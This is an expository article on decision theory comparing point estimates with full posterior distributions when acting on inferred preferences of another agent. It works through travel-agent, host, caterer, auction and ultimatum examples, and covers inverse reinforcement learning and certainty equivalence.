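# Point estimates versus full posteriors when acting on beliefs about another agent's preferences

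## Beliefs about what another agent wants

People and organisations often act on guesses about what somebody else wants, as when a travel agent books a holiday for a client or a seller names a price to a buyer. The result depends on preferences that the decision maker cannot observe directly. Decision theory, the study of choice when outcomes are uncertain, treats these preferences like any other unknown quantity. The decision maker lists what the other agent might want and assigns each possibility a probability based on the evidence.

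A decision maker with beliefs about another agent's preferences can act on them in two ways. One is to pick the single best guess and act as though it were correct. The other is to keep all the possibilities and take the option that does best on average across them. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) describes the first approach, treating an estimate as the truth, as the benchmark that practitioners use most. The second takes more computation and relies on probabilities that the decision maker may have reason to doubt. Working out the benefit of this extra effort requires a few definitions.

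### Utility functions and their scale

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. The numbers also reflect strength of preference, which is defined by the agent's choices among gambles. Suppose a client likes the coast best, a lake town less, and the mountains least, and we give the coast a utility of 1 and the mountains a utility of 0. We then offer her either the lake for certain or a lottery that sends her to the coast with probability p and to the mountains otherwise. The lake's utility is the value of p at which she is indifferent between the two, say 0.8.

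John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s when this construction works. The agent must be able to rank any two lotteries, and if she ranks A above B and B above C, she must rank A above C. No outcome may be infinitely better or worse than another, and mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison must not change the ranking. An agent who meets these four conditions chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

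The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 10 and add 5, the coast, the lake and the mountains get 15, 13 and 5. The lottery is then worth 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 13, the same as the lake, so the client is still indifferent. Squaring the original numbers gives 1, 0.64 and 0, which keeps the order of the three places but changes the client's choice. The lottery is still worth 0.8 and the lake only 0.64, so a client with these utilities would gamble. Preferences over lotteries therefore determine a utility function only up to a shift and a positive rescaling. One client's choices don't show whether her "1" is larger than another client's, and the same problem arises when averaging utilities across different hypotheses about one person.

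### From observed choices to a posterior

A decision maker seldom gets to ask about lotteries. Usually the evidence is a handful of ordinary choices, and people sometimes choose the thing they like less. A standard model of such noisy choice gives the probability that an agent with utility function u picks x over y as

P(x over y) = 1/(1 + exp(−b(u(x) − u(y)))).

The precision b measures how sensitive the agent is to differences in utility. At b = 0 she picks either option with equal probability, and as b grows she picks the better one more reliably. For any positive b, she makes a mistake less often the more utility it loses her. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, use the version for any number of options, in which the probability of each option is proportional to exp(b × its utility). They compared several models of human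 play on ten data sets from two-player games, and the most accurate of the established models combined this kind of error with a limit on how many steps ahead people reason.

Only the difference u(x) − u(y) enters the formula, so adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the predictions, but doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling b. Wright and Leyton-Brown count this as a problem, because two utility functions that represent the same preferences can then give different predictions. They note that the model still makes sense if people play differently when the stakes are bigger. Someone inferring preferences from choices can learn only the product of b and the utility difference, and has to assume one of the two to get the other.

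Suppose b = 1 and the client is one of two types, a coast-lover or a mountain-lover. Both types have a utility of 0.8 for the lake. A coast-lover has a utility of 1 for the coast and 0 for the mountains, and a mountain-lover has the reverse. The coast's utility minus the mountains' is therefore +1 for a coast-lover and −1 for a mountain-lover. The travel agent's prior, its belief before seeing any evidence, gives each type a probability of 1/2.

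The agent then sees the client choose the coast over the mountains. A coast-lover does that with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73 and a mountain-lover with probability 0.27. Bayes' theorem, which Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, present as the rational way to revise a degree of belief, says to multiply each prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, and then to divide by the total:

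(0.5 × 0.73)/(0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73.

The resulting distribution over types is the posterior. If successive choices are independent given the client's type, the odds are multiplied by e, about 2.72, each time the client chooses the coast again. Three such choices in a row give odds of about 20 to 1, or a probability of 0.95.

| Choices of the coast seen | Probability of a coast-lover | Mean gap, coast minus mountains | Standard deviation of the gap |
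|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.43 |

The last column shows how widely the posterior is spread over the candidates. For a posterior that is flat over an interval, half the interval's length measures this spread.

More evidence does not always narrow the posterior. If the client picks the coast once and the mountains once, the agent is back at even odds with a spread of 1. More evidence always narrows the posterior in a model described by Sosa and colleagues, which has a normal prior with variance τ² and n independent readings, each with normal noise of variance 1. The posterior variance is then 1/(1/τ² + n). If the readings are the client's own ratings of how much more she likes the coast, and τ² = 1, three ratings cut the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5, whatever the ratings are.

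### Reducing the posterior to one estimate

A point estimate replaces the whole posterior with one utility function. Several methods can produce this estimate, and their results can differ.

The posterior mean is the average of the candidate utility functions, each weighted by its probability. After one choice of the coast, it gives the coast 0.73, the lake 0.80 and the mountains 0.27, a set of utilities that neither type has. The posterior mode, also called the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate, is the most probable candidate, here the coast-lover. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the candidate under which the observed choices were most probable, regardless of the prior. Here it is also the coast-lover.

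The mode and the maximum-likelihood estimate agree here only because the prior was even. If the travel agent had started with a probability of 0.2 for the coast-lover, seeing the client choose the coast once would have raised it to 0.40. The mode would then be the mountain-lover, while the maximum-likelihood estimate would still be the coast-lover. The mean gap would be −0.19, a mild preference for the mountains. Maximum likelihood can also fail on small samples. If the gap can be any real number and the client has chosen the coast three times out of three, a larger gap always makes those choices more probable, so there is no finite estimate, a problem that a sensible prior prevents.

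Statisticians often choose among these estimates by how bad they consider each possible error. The mean minimises the expected squared error, and the mode is the natural choice when every error is equally bad, whatever its size. Both criteria measure the error in the estimate, but a decision maker cares about the option that the estimate leads them to choose. *Progression to the mean* (2026), on predictions of clinical risk, shows how different estimates can lead to different actions. In its setting, the net benefit of treating a patient is a linear function of the probability of a bad outcome, so the doctor should treat when the posterior mean of that probability exceeds a threshold. The maximum-likelihood prediction for the same patient can fall on the other side of that threshold.

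None of these estimates includes the spread. As Wright and Leyton-Brown point out, a maximum-likelihood estimate doesn't show how far a parameter could move before the model's predictions became much worse, so they also computed posteriors. For the average number of steps of strategic reasoning that players take, an influential earlier recommendation was 1.5, but the posterior put 99% of its probability between 0.51 and 0.59. A single fitted value near 0.55 would also have contradicted the recommendation, but it would not have shown how improbable 1.5 was given the data.

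### Acting for the other agent, and acting alongside or against it

Let a be an option open to the decision maker and t the other agent's utility function. The decision maker's payoff is V(a, t). The definition of V depends on which of two roles the decision maker has.

An assistant or adviser acts for the other agent and succeeds by giving that agent what it wants, so V(a, t) is the utility that type t assigns to the result of action a. If the travel agent books the lake, the utility is 0.8 whichever type the client is.

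A seller, a bargainer or a driver at a junction acts alongside or against the other agent and has their own payoff. The other agent's preferences matter because they govern what that agent will do next. A seller who asks a price a earns a if the item is worth at least that much to the buyer, and nothing otherwise. V does not include the buyer's satisfaction. If the buyer chooses noisily, V(a, t) is the seller's average earnings over the buyer's possible replies, weighted by the noisy-choice probabilities.

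Some decision makers, such as a travel agent on commission, are both seller and assistant, and their V is a mixture. A seller measures every payoff in money, whatever the buyer's type. An assistant's payoffs are the other agent's utilities, and comparing them across types assumes that a utility of 1 is the same amount for the coast-lover and the mountain-lover.

### The cost of collapsing

Write W(a) for the payoff of option a averaged over the posterior:

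W(a) = Σ p(t) V(a, t),

where the sum runs over the candidate utility functions and p(t) is the posterior probability of each. (With a continuum of candidates an integral replaces the sum.) The Bayes choice is the option with the highest W. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, derives this rule for any decision maker who wants the highest average payoff. Such a decision maker needs nothing from the evidence beyond the posterior, and gains nothing by randomising among options. Sosa and colleagues give the axiomatic argument for the same criterion, in which five conditions on coherent preference leave maximising expected utility as the only permissible rule.

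The plug-in choice is the option that maximises V(a, t̂), where t̂ is the point estimate. The cost of collapsing the posterior to that estimate is

W(Bayes choice) − W(plug-in choice).

The loss in W from making the plug-in choice instead of the Bayes choice is never negative, because the Bayes choice by definition maximises W over all available options, including the plug-in choice. The loss is zero exactly when the plug-in choice also maximises W.

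After the client chooses the coast once, the travel agent's expected utilities are 0.73 for the coast, 0.80 for the lake and 0.27 for the mountains, so the Bayes choice is the lake. An agent who collapses the posterior to its mode treats the client as certain to be a coast-lover and books the coast, losing 0.07 in expected utility. If the probability of a coast-lover were barely above one half, the same policy would lose almost 0.30. After the client chooses the coast a second time, the probability of a coast-lover reaches 0.88 and the coast has a higher expected utility than the lake, so the policy loses nothing. An agent who collapses the posterior to its mean loses nothing at any stage of this example, because the mean utility function ranks the three places exactly as W does.

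Even when the mode leads to the right booking, it also makes the agent overestimate the payoff. The agent expects 1, but the posterior average is 0.88 after two choices and 0.95 after three. Simeone warns that someone who plugs in a maximum-likelihood estimate is prone to this kind of disappointment.

The loss from collapsing the posterior to a point estimate is guaranteed to be non-negative only on average, under the decision maker's own posterior. If the client is in fact a coast-lover, the agent who booked the coast delivers 1 and the one who used the full posterior delivers 0.8. If the posterior is badly wrong, the plug-in choice may also do better in the long run. The formula leaves out the work of computing W. It also doesn't measure the value of information, which is the gain from learning the client's type before booking and would add a further 0.20 in this example.

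Decision analysts call the same quantity the "expected value of including uncertainty", or EVIU. Max Henrion introduced it in his 1982 doctoral thesis. *The Value of Knowing How Little You Know* (Morgan and Henrion, 2012) is a chapter of their 1990 book *Uncertainty* that the publisher later put online. It connects the theme to Socrates, whose wisdom lay in recognising his own ignorance. Morgan and Henrion argue that subjective probabilities let an analyst put that recognition to practical use.

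Henrion's *Catching a plane example and EVIU* illustrates the difference between using a point estimate and using the full distribution with the decision of when to leave home for a flight. If every uncertain time is fixed at its median, the traveller should leave 80 minutes before departure and will waste no time. When the uncertainty is included, the best time to leave is about 110 minutes before departure, and a traveller who allows only 80 misses the plane about half the time. The best time is earlier because missing a flight is far worse than waiting an extra half hour at the gate.

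The measured cost of ignoring uncertainty depends on which point estimate replaces the distribution. Henrion's baseline is the median, while other analysts use the mean. *Modelling uncertainty in coupled electricity and gas systems* (Riepin, Möbius and Müsgens, 2020) calculates the "expected cost of ignoring uncertainty" for investment in European power plants. It replaces the uncertain inputs with their expected values, finds the best investment plan for those values, and then holds that plan fixed while calculating its expected cost across three scenarios. From this it subtracts the expected cost of the plan made with all three scenarios in view. It then repeats the calculation treating each scenario in turn as certain, which gives four different costs for the same distribution.

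## The case for a single estimate

Whenever the payoff is linear in the unknown utilities and the other agent doesn't react to the choice, a single utility function, the posterior mean, leads to the same option as the full posterior. The travel agent in the holiday example therefore lost nothing at any stage by using only the posterior mean to book.

### Payoffs that are linear in utility

Suppose that option a leads to outcome x with probability q(x | a), and that these probabilities are the same whatever the other agent wants. If the other agent has utility function u_t, an assistant's payoff is the expected utility

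V(a, t) = Σ_x q(x | a) u_t(x).

Each utility enters this sum multiplied by a fixed number, which is what makes the payoff linear in the utility function. Averaging over the posterior gives

W(a) = Σ_t p(t) Σ_x q(x | a) u_t(x) = Σ_x q(x | a) Σ_t p(t) u_t(x) = Σ_x q(x | a) ū(x),

where ū(x) is the posterior mean utility of outcome x. The middle step only changes the order of the two sums. The last expression is the payoff the decision maker would calculate if they were certain that the other agent's utility function was ū. Every option therefore gets the same score from the posterior mean as from the whole posterior, and the cost of collapsing is zero. Subtracting a cost that depends only on the option doesn't affect the proof, because the cost is the same for every candidate.

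The mean gives each option the same score as the full posterior, not just the same ranking, so it also gives the correct expected payoff, which the mode did not do for the travel agent. The mean utilities may not match any possible client, but this doesn't matter because the agent uses them only to score the options.

The spread of the posterior doesn't affect the decision. A host should treat a guest whose utility for a dish is certainly 0.2 the same as one whose utility is equally likely to be +1 or −0.6. The mean can also take far less space to store. With ten outcomes and five possible utility levels for each, a full posterior consists of 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, probabilities, while the mean consists of ten numbers.

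### Decisions in sequence

The argument extends to a decision maker who takes many steps. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) studies a learner that watches an expert, infers a posterior over the expert's goals, and then has to act in the same environment. The environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Each state s has a reward R(s), which the learner doesn't know. A reward received n steps ahead is multiplied by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. A policy π assigns an action to every state.

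If T is the matrix of transition probabilities under policy π, the values of starting in each state satisfy V = R + γTV, and therefore

V = (I − γT)⁻¹ R.

Each row of the matrix (I − γT)⁻¹ lists how many discounted visits the policy makes to each state from a given start. With γ = 0.9, a policy that stays in one state forever makes 10 discounted visits to it, so a mean reward of 0.3 there gives a value of 3. Because the visits don't depend on the reward function, the policy's value is again linear in the reward function, and its average over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward function.

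This implies Ramachandran and Amir's theorem that the policy that is optimal for the mean reward function minimises the expected policy loss, which is the shortfall in value from the policy that would be best if the rewards were known. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, known transition probabilities and discount factor, and bounded rewards that depend only on the state. It also assumes that the policy is stationary, so it always takes the same action in the same state, and that the distribution over reward functions stays fixed while the policy runs.

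The published statement is slightly too broad. It covers every p-norm, a family of ways to combine the shortfalls at different starting states into one number, but the proof works only for p = 1, where the shortfalls add up. Suppose two reward functions are equally probable, and the learner has to accept a shortfall of 3 at one state under the second. At another state, action A falls short by 1 under the first function only, and action B falls short by 1.1 under the second only. With p = 1, A is better, with an average of ½(1 + 3) = 2.00 against ½(3 + 1.1) = 2.05 for B. With p = 2, the square root of the sum of squares, B is better, because A still averages 2.00 but B averages ½√(3² + 1.1²) = 1.60. This doesn't matter to a decision maker who wants the highest average payoff from a given start, since the proof covers that case.

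*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same linearity to show that the policy based on the mean reward function minimises Bayesian regret (the posterior average of the shortfall) in any one environment. It then considers a set of environments in which the best policy always has zero Bayesian regret. There, the policy based on the mean is optimal for every candidate reward function, however much the candidates differ, so some of the spread in a posterior is harmless.

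In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) extended the theorem to continuous states and actions, provided that these form compact sets, total returns are bounded and the reward function is continuous. They also showed how to estimate the posterior mean without writing down a posterior, by training a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards and penalising its squared errors. Since the mean is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error, the network's predictions approach the posterior mean as the data grow, if the network is flexible enough and training finds the best fit.

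In one test, a simulated robot arm gestured toward the place where an object should go, without picking anything up. Policies trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for policies trained on the true rewards. The method did worse when the labelled examples missed regions that a policy later explored. In those cases, the inferred reward function sometimes had false peaks, and the policy moved toward them. A decision maker who relies on the mean needs it to be accurate for every outcome that the available options could lead to, including outcomes nobody has observed.

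### Why the mode has no such defence

A host is choosing between a plain dish, which gives the guest a utility of 0, and an unusual one, which the guest enjoys (+1) with probability 0.6 and loathes (−10) with probability 0.4. The guest probably enjoys the unusual dish, so a host who acts on the mode serves it. Its mean utility is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, so a host who acts on the mean serves the plain dish instead. The linearity proof shows that acting on the mean maximizes expected payoff, and in this case acting on the mode lowers that payoff by 3.4.

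A host who acts on the mode switches to the unusual dish once the probability of enjoyment, p, passes 0.5. The Bayes choice switches only when p > 10(1 − p), which means p above 10/11, or about 0.91. Between these thresholds, the mode leads to the wrong dish, and just above 0.5 the expected loss is 4.5. The loss has no upper limit. If the guest might have an allergy worth −100, serving the dish at p = 0.6 has an expected loss of 39.4, even though the mode is still the guest who enjoys it. The posterior median, which minimises the expected absolute error, leads to the same choice as the mode because it equals +1 in both versions.

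Many practical methods have relied on the posterior mode. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that five earlier methods for inferring rewards all amount to finding a posterior mode, each with its own prior and measure of fit to the behaviour. They preferred the mode to the mean, and argued that the mean can lead to actions the expert would never take because it averages over all reward functions, including infinitely many that don't fit the observed behaviour.

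Choi and Kim's example is a chain of five states. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the best policy is to head right from every state, as the observed expert does. Choi and Kim calculated the posterior for the two end rewards. Under the posterior mean, the best action in the leftmost state was to stay there, whereas the expert's policy was optimal under the posterior mode.

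The example is a weaker objection to using the mean than it appears. The reward functions that make the expert's policy optimal are the solutions to a set of linear inequalities, and any average of those solutions is also a solution. If the posterior gave probability only to those reward functions, its mean would be one of them. The mean falls outside this set because the model of noisy choice allows for mistakes by the expert, which leaves substantial probability on reward functions under which heading right was a mistake. Staying put has the higher expected value if the expert is as fallible as the model assumes, and if the expert never errs, both the noise model and the resulting posterior are wrong.

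Choi and Kim also ran tests on grids of up to 1,024 squares, where the simulated expert behaved optimally. With the correct prior, the mode lost less value than the mean in all four problem sizes for which they had results for both. In the smallest problem, the mode lost 0.16 and the mean lost 2.21. In the largest, the mode lost 0.77 and the mean lost 0.90. Their figures for the mean were approximations from random sampling, and the likelihood again allowed for errors that the expert didn't make. So the results don't contradict the theorem, but they are a reason to be careful about how one computes a mean and from what posterior.

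### Quadratic payoffs

Decision makers often describe the other agent by a parameter instead of a list of utilities. For example, a host who sets a room's temperature a may be unsure of the guest's ideal temperature t. The host can average the guest's possible utility functions, which the linearity proof shows to be safe, or average t and use the utility function of a guest with that ideal. Averaging t is simpler and more common, but it generally gives a different answer.

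The two agree when the payoff is quadratic. Let the guest's utility be −(a − t)², and let t have posterior mean m and spread s. Then

W(a) = −(a − m)² − s².

The spread lowers the expected payoff by the same amount at every setting, so the best setting is the mean, m, whatever the spread. Using any other estimate e lowers the expected payoff by a further (e − m)². If the guest's ideal is 18 degrees with probability 0.75 and 26 degrees with probability 0.25, the mean is 20, and a host who sets the room to the mode of 18 has an expected payoff 4 lower than at 20.

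Economists call this property certainty equivalence, a term that Herbert Simon introduced in 1956. He and Henri Theil extended it to plans over many periods. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, considered a planner who will revise later actions as information comes in. Under certain conditions, the planner's best first action is the same as if every uncertain quantity were sure to equal its mean. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, list a standard set of conditions: the payoff in each period is quadratic, the state changes linearly, the random shocks follow a normal distribution, and the planner knows everything in the model except the shocks. The planner can then work out the best response to a known future and, as a separate step, replace the unknown values with forecasts.

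Uncertainty still makes such a planner worse off, though it does not change the best action. QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence* illustrates this with a quantity y that the planner tries to keep near zero while random shocks with standard deviation σ move it. Both deviations from zero and corrections add to the planner's loss. With the lecture's numbers, the best correction is about −0.52y at every noise level from σ = 0 to σ = 3, while the shocks add about 28σ² to the expected total loss. The unknowns in these models are outside disturbances such as prices, but the algebra is the same if the unknown is an ideal point that drifts with the other agent's mood.

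Certainty equivalence can fail when the payoff has a different shape. If the loss is the distance |a − t| instead of its square, acting on the mean of t can produce an expected loss up to three times the lowest achievable. *Certainty equivalence* (2024), a set of lecture notes, proves this bound, which goes back to Witsenhausen's work of 1969, and gives an example that comes close to it. The decision maker must choose −1 or +1, and the other agent's ideal is −1 with probability 0.99 and 99 with probability 0.01. The mean is 0, so the two options look equally good, and if the remote ideal were slightly beyond 99, the mean would favour +1. But the expected distance is 1 for −1 and 2.96 for +1, so acting on the mode, −1, is better. Maximising the mean utility function, −E|a − t|, also selects −1, because it is the same as minimising the expected distance.

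### Smooth payoffs and small spreads

Few payoffs are exactly quadratic, but many are smooth, and a smooth function is close to quadratic over a short enough range. Malinvaud (1969), in *First Order Certainty Equivalence*, showed that the property holds approximately whenever the functions involved are differentiable. For a single choice, the size of the loss takes only a few lines to derive.

Let the parameter t have mean m and spread s, and write subscripts for derivatives, so that V_a is the rate at which the payoff changes with a. The plug-in choice a₀ satisfies V_a(a₀, m) = 0. The Bayes choice instead makes the average of V_a over the posterior equal to zero. Expanding V_a around the mean, and noting that deviations from the mean average to zero and their squares to s², we get

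E[V_a(a, t)] ≈ V_a(a, m) + ½ V_att s².

If the Bayes choice is a₀ + d, the first term on the right is about V_aa d. Setting the sum to zero gives

d ≈ V_att s² / (2|V_aa|),

where V_aa is negative because a₀ is a maximum. Near its peak, W falls away by about ½|V_aa|d² at a distance d, so the cost of collapsing to the mean of t is roughly

(V_att)² s⁴ / (8|V_aa|).

The loss is proportional to s⁴ because it scales with the square of a shift that is proportional to s², so halving the spread divides the loss by 16. The third derivative V_att is zero if the payoff is quadratic, and also if it is linear in t, so the formula agrees with both exact results.

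A caterer decides what quantity a of a dish to prepare. Each unit is worth exp(t) to the client, the total cost of preparation is a²/2, and t is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The payoff is V = −a²/2 + a exp(t), so V_aa = −1 and, at t = 0, V_att = 1. The plug-in choice, which sets t to 0, is a = 1. The Bayes choice is the mean of exp(t), which is exp(s²/2), so the exact expected loss from using the plug-in choice is ½(exp(s²/2) − 1)².

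| Spread s | Bayes choice | Loss by the formula | Exact loss | Exact loss as a share of the best expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.125 | 0.21 | 15% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 2.0 | 20.4 | 75% |

The loss from using a single estimate is too small to justify using the full posterior when the spread, s, is 0.2. The loss is a thousand times larger when s is 1, and the formula understates it by 40% because the expansion ignores higher powers of s.

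But this payoff is linear in exp(t), the value of a unit to the client, so a caterer who uses the posterior mean of that value loses nothing, however wide the posterior is. The whole loss in the table comes from averaging the logarithm of the value instead. Choosing which quantity to average can therefore matter more than choosing between a single estimate and the full posterior.

### Equal incomes from equal ignorance

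The economist Abba Lerner used an average utility function to argue for equal incomes in *The Economics of Control* (1944). A planner has a fixed sum to divide among n people and wants the largest total satisfaction. Each extra pound adds less satisfaction than the one before, but some people get more satisfaction from a given income than others, and the planner doesn't know who they are. Lerner treated every way of matching the utility functions to the people as equally probable.

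Each person then has the same mean utility function ū, the average of all n functions, and the expected total from giving person i an income of y_i is

ū(y₁) + ū(y₂) + … + ū(y_n).

Since ū is an average of functions with diminishing marginal utility, it has diminishing marginal utility too. Moving a pound from a richer person to a poorer one therefore raises the sum until all incomes are equal. The division that maximises the sum depends only on the average of the n functions.

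Suppose a planner has 100 to divide between two people, one with utility √y and the other with 3√y. A planner who knew which was which would give them 10 and 90, for a total utility of 31.6. Giving the 90 to the wrong person yields only 19.0. An equal split yields 28.3 either way. Compared with the equal split, a planner who guesses who should get the 90 is equally likely to gain 3.3 or lose 9.3, and averages a total of 25.3.

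Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, admired the proof because it works even though the planner can't compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Friedman (1947), in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, stated its assumptions more exactly. The planner need not know who gets more satisfaction, but it must be meaningful to compare people's satisfactions and add them up. People must care only about their own income, with diminishing marginal utility, and total income must not depend on how the planner divides it. Lerner accepted that this last assumption is false, since equal pay weakens the incentive to produce, and he allowed that equality would have to be balanced against incentives.

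The main objection is that a planner who knows nothing about who has which utility function isn't entitled to call the matchings equally probable. *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity* (Stewart 2021) quotes Ian Little's reply that "From complete ignorance nothing but complete ignorance can follow". Friedman also disliked the appeal to ignorance, and instead assumed that, across the population, income is statistically independent of people's capacity to enjoy it. Evening out incomes among people with the same capacity then raises their total satisfaction, and because independence gives every such group the same average income, everyone ends up with the same amount. Stewart instead let the planner entertain every possible probability distribution at once. Equal division remained acceptable under most of the decision rules he considered, but some of those rules also permitted very unequal divisions.

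The objection is to the source of Lerner's probabilities, not to the use of averages. The planner still needs only each person's mean utility function. If the planner has evidence that the first of the two people has the utility function 3√y with probability 0.7, the mean utility functions become 2.4√y for that person and 1.6√y for the other, and the best division is about 69 and 31.

### What the argument requires

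The exact result requires the probabilities q(x | a) to be the same for every candidate utility function. This holds for an assistant serving a passive guest, but not for a seller whose buyer can walk away, because what the buyer wants determines whether the sale happens. The payoff must also be linear in the quantity the decision maker averages, or quadratic in the form required for certainty equivalence. Otherwise, the payoff must be smooth and the posterior narrow enough that a loss of order s⁴ is negligible. The mean alone is not enough for a decision maker who dislikes variable payoffs for their own sake, because that decision maker has a different objective.

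For the mean to be enough, the choice must also be final, or at least not affect what the decision maker learns before the next choice. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem holds the distribution over rewards fixed, so it does not account for the benefit of learning what the expert wants by acting. The decision maker also still has to compute or approximate the posterior to get the mean, and errors in the posterior can make the mean wrong.

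The last requirement is a common scale for utilities under different hypotheses. Boutilier (2003) pointed out that decisions based on averaging over utility functions are sensitive to how one represents each function. In the host's case, multiplying all the utilities of the guest who loathes the unusual dish by 0.1 leaves that guest's preferences unchanged, with the plain dish still at 0 and the unusual one now at −1. But the mean utility of the unusual dish rises from −3.4 to 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so the host should now serve it.

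## When the other agent responds to the choice

The linearity proof does not cover a seller whose buyer can walk away, or any other decision maker whose choice the other agent can accept, refuse or retaliate against. In these cases the payoff takes the form

V(a, t) = v(a, r(a, t)),

where r(a, t) is the reply that type t makes to option a, and v is what the decision maker gets from that option and that reply together. A small change in the other agent's utilities can reverse the reply. A buyer who values a vase at 50.01 buys it at a price of 50, while one who values it at 49.99 does not. Doubling the first buyer's valuation changes nothing. The reply of an agent with average utilities can therefore be very different from the average of the replies.

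### Games of incomplete information

Early game theory dealt almost entirely with players who know each other's payoffs. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, called this a major deficiency and blamed an infinite regress for the slow progress on games where players lack this knowledge. Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's profits. It also depends on what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's profits, on what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's beliefs, and so on without end. To represent all these beliefs, the firm would need probability distributions over probability distributions at every level.

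Harsanyi replaced the regress with a lottery. Before anyone moves, chance assigns each player a type, which includes the player's payoffs and what the player knows about the others. Each player learns only their own type, but everyone knows the lottery's probabilities. For each of the two firms, one part of the lottery sets its costs and financial resources, and another sets how much it learns about its rival. Each player's beliefs at every level then come from conditioning the same joint distribution on what that player has learned.

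A strategy in such a game is a rule that gives an action for each type the player might be. *Modeling Other Players with Bayesian Beliefs for Games with Incomplete Information* (Zhang, Imani and Lan, 2024) defines a Bayesian equilibrium as a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can raise their expected payoff, given their beliefs, by changing only their own strategy. The distribution over types is part of the game's definition, so if it changes, a player may act differently even though their own payoffs have stayed the same.

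A sealed-bid auction shows how the beliefs and the strategies fit together. Two bidders want a painting, the higher bid wins, and the winner pays what they bid. Each bidder's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and only that bidder knows it. Suppose the rival always bids half their value. A bid of b then wins if the rival's value is below 2b, which has probability 2b, so a bidder with value v expects to gain

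(v − b) × 2b.

This is largest at b = v/2. Bidding half one's value is the best reply to a rival who does the same, so the rule is an equilibrium.

Now suppose one bidder replaces the distribution with a point estimate, treating the rival's value as certain to be 1/2. This bidder expects a rival bid of 1/4 and bids slightly more. With a value of 1, the bidder wins half the time and gains 0.375 on average, whereas a bid of 1/2 would have gained 0.5. With a value of 0.2, the bidder expects no chance of a profitable win and stays out, forgoing an average gain of 0.02. Only a bidder whose value is exactly 1/2 loses nothing, because the point estimate and the full distribution then lead to the same bid.

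The lottery requires players to agree on its probabilities. Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968) calls a game consistent if all the players' beliefs follow from one basic distribution, and proves that this distribution is essentially unique. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* notes that the relation between equilibria of this kind and ordinary subjective probability has been controversial.

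A decision maker can avoid the controversy when the other agent moves last and already knows everything that matters to them. For example, a buyer who sees a price on a label compares it with her own valuation, and what she thinks the seller believes doesn't affect her choice. The seller then needs only a posterior over her valuations, and again looks for the option with the highest W.

### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

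The simplest problem of this kind is an ultimatum. The decision maker divides a pie of size 1 by offering the other agent a share x. If the other agent accepts, the decision maker keeps 1 − x, and if the other agent refuses, both get nothing. The other agent's type t is the least share they will accept. The decision maker's posterior for t has distribution function F, so F(x) is the probability that an offer of x succeeds, and density f. The expected payoff is

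W(x) = (1 − x)F(x).

Raising the offer by a small amount h wins over additional types with probability f(x)h, and each of these deals is worth 1 − x. It also costs h in every deal that would have gone through anyway, which has probability F(x). At an optimum inside the range of possible types, these two effects balance:

(1 − x)f(x) = F(x).

Under this condition, the best offer depends on how many types lie close to it and how many lie below it, not on the mean or any other single estimate of t.

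Let t be uniformly distributed with mean 0.3 and half-width w, where w is at most 0.3 so that no one demands a negative share. A plug-in decision maker offers 0.3. If w is 0, the offer succeeds and earns 0.7. If w is above 0, t exceeds 0.3 half the time, so the same offer earns 0.7 × ½ = 0.35 on average.

For the Bayes choice, F(x) = (x − 0.3 + w)/(2w) and f(x) = 1/(2w), so the balance condition gives x = (1.3 − w)/2. When w is below 0.7/3, or about 0.233, this solution exceeds 0.3 + w, the most that any type demands. There is no reason to offer more than that, so the best offer is 0.3 + w, which every type accepts. When w is above 0.7/3, the best offer is (1.3 − w)/2, which some types refuse.

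| Half-width w | Best offer | Chance of acceptance | Expected payoff of best offer | Cost of collapsing to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.233 | 0.533 | 1 | 0.467 | 0.117 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.417 | 0.067 |

Replacing the posterior with a point estimate loses the most when the decision maker is almost certain. With smooth payoffs, a narrow posterior made the loss negligible. Here the loss approaches 0.35, half of the expected payoff, as w shrinks towards 0, and disappears only when w is exactly 0. The plug-in offer is the least that the other agent would accept if the estimate were exactly right, so the agent rejects it if its true minimum is even slightly higher.

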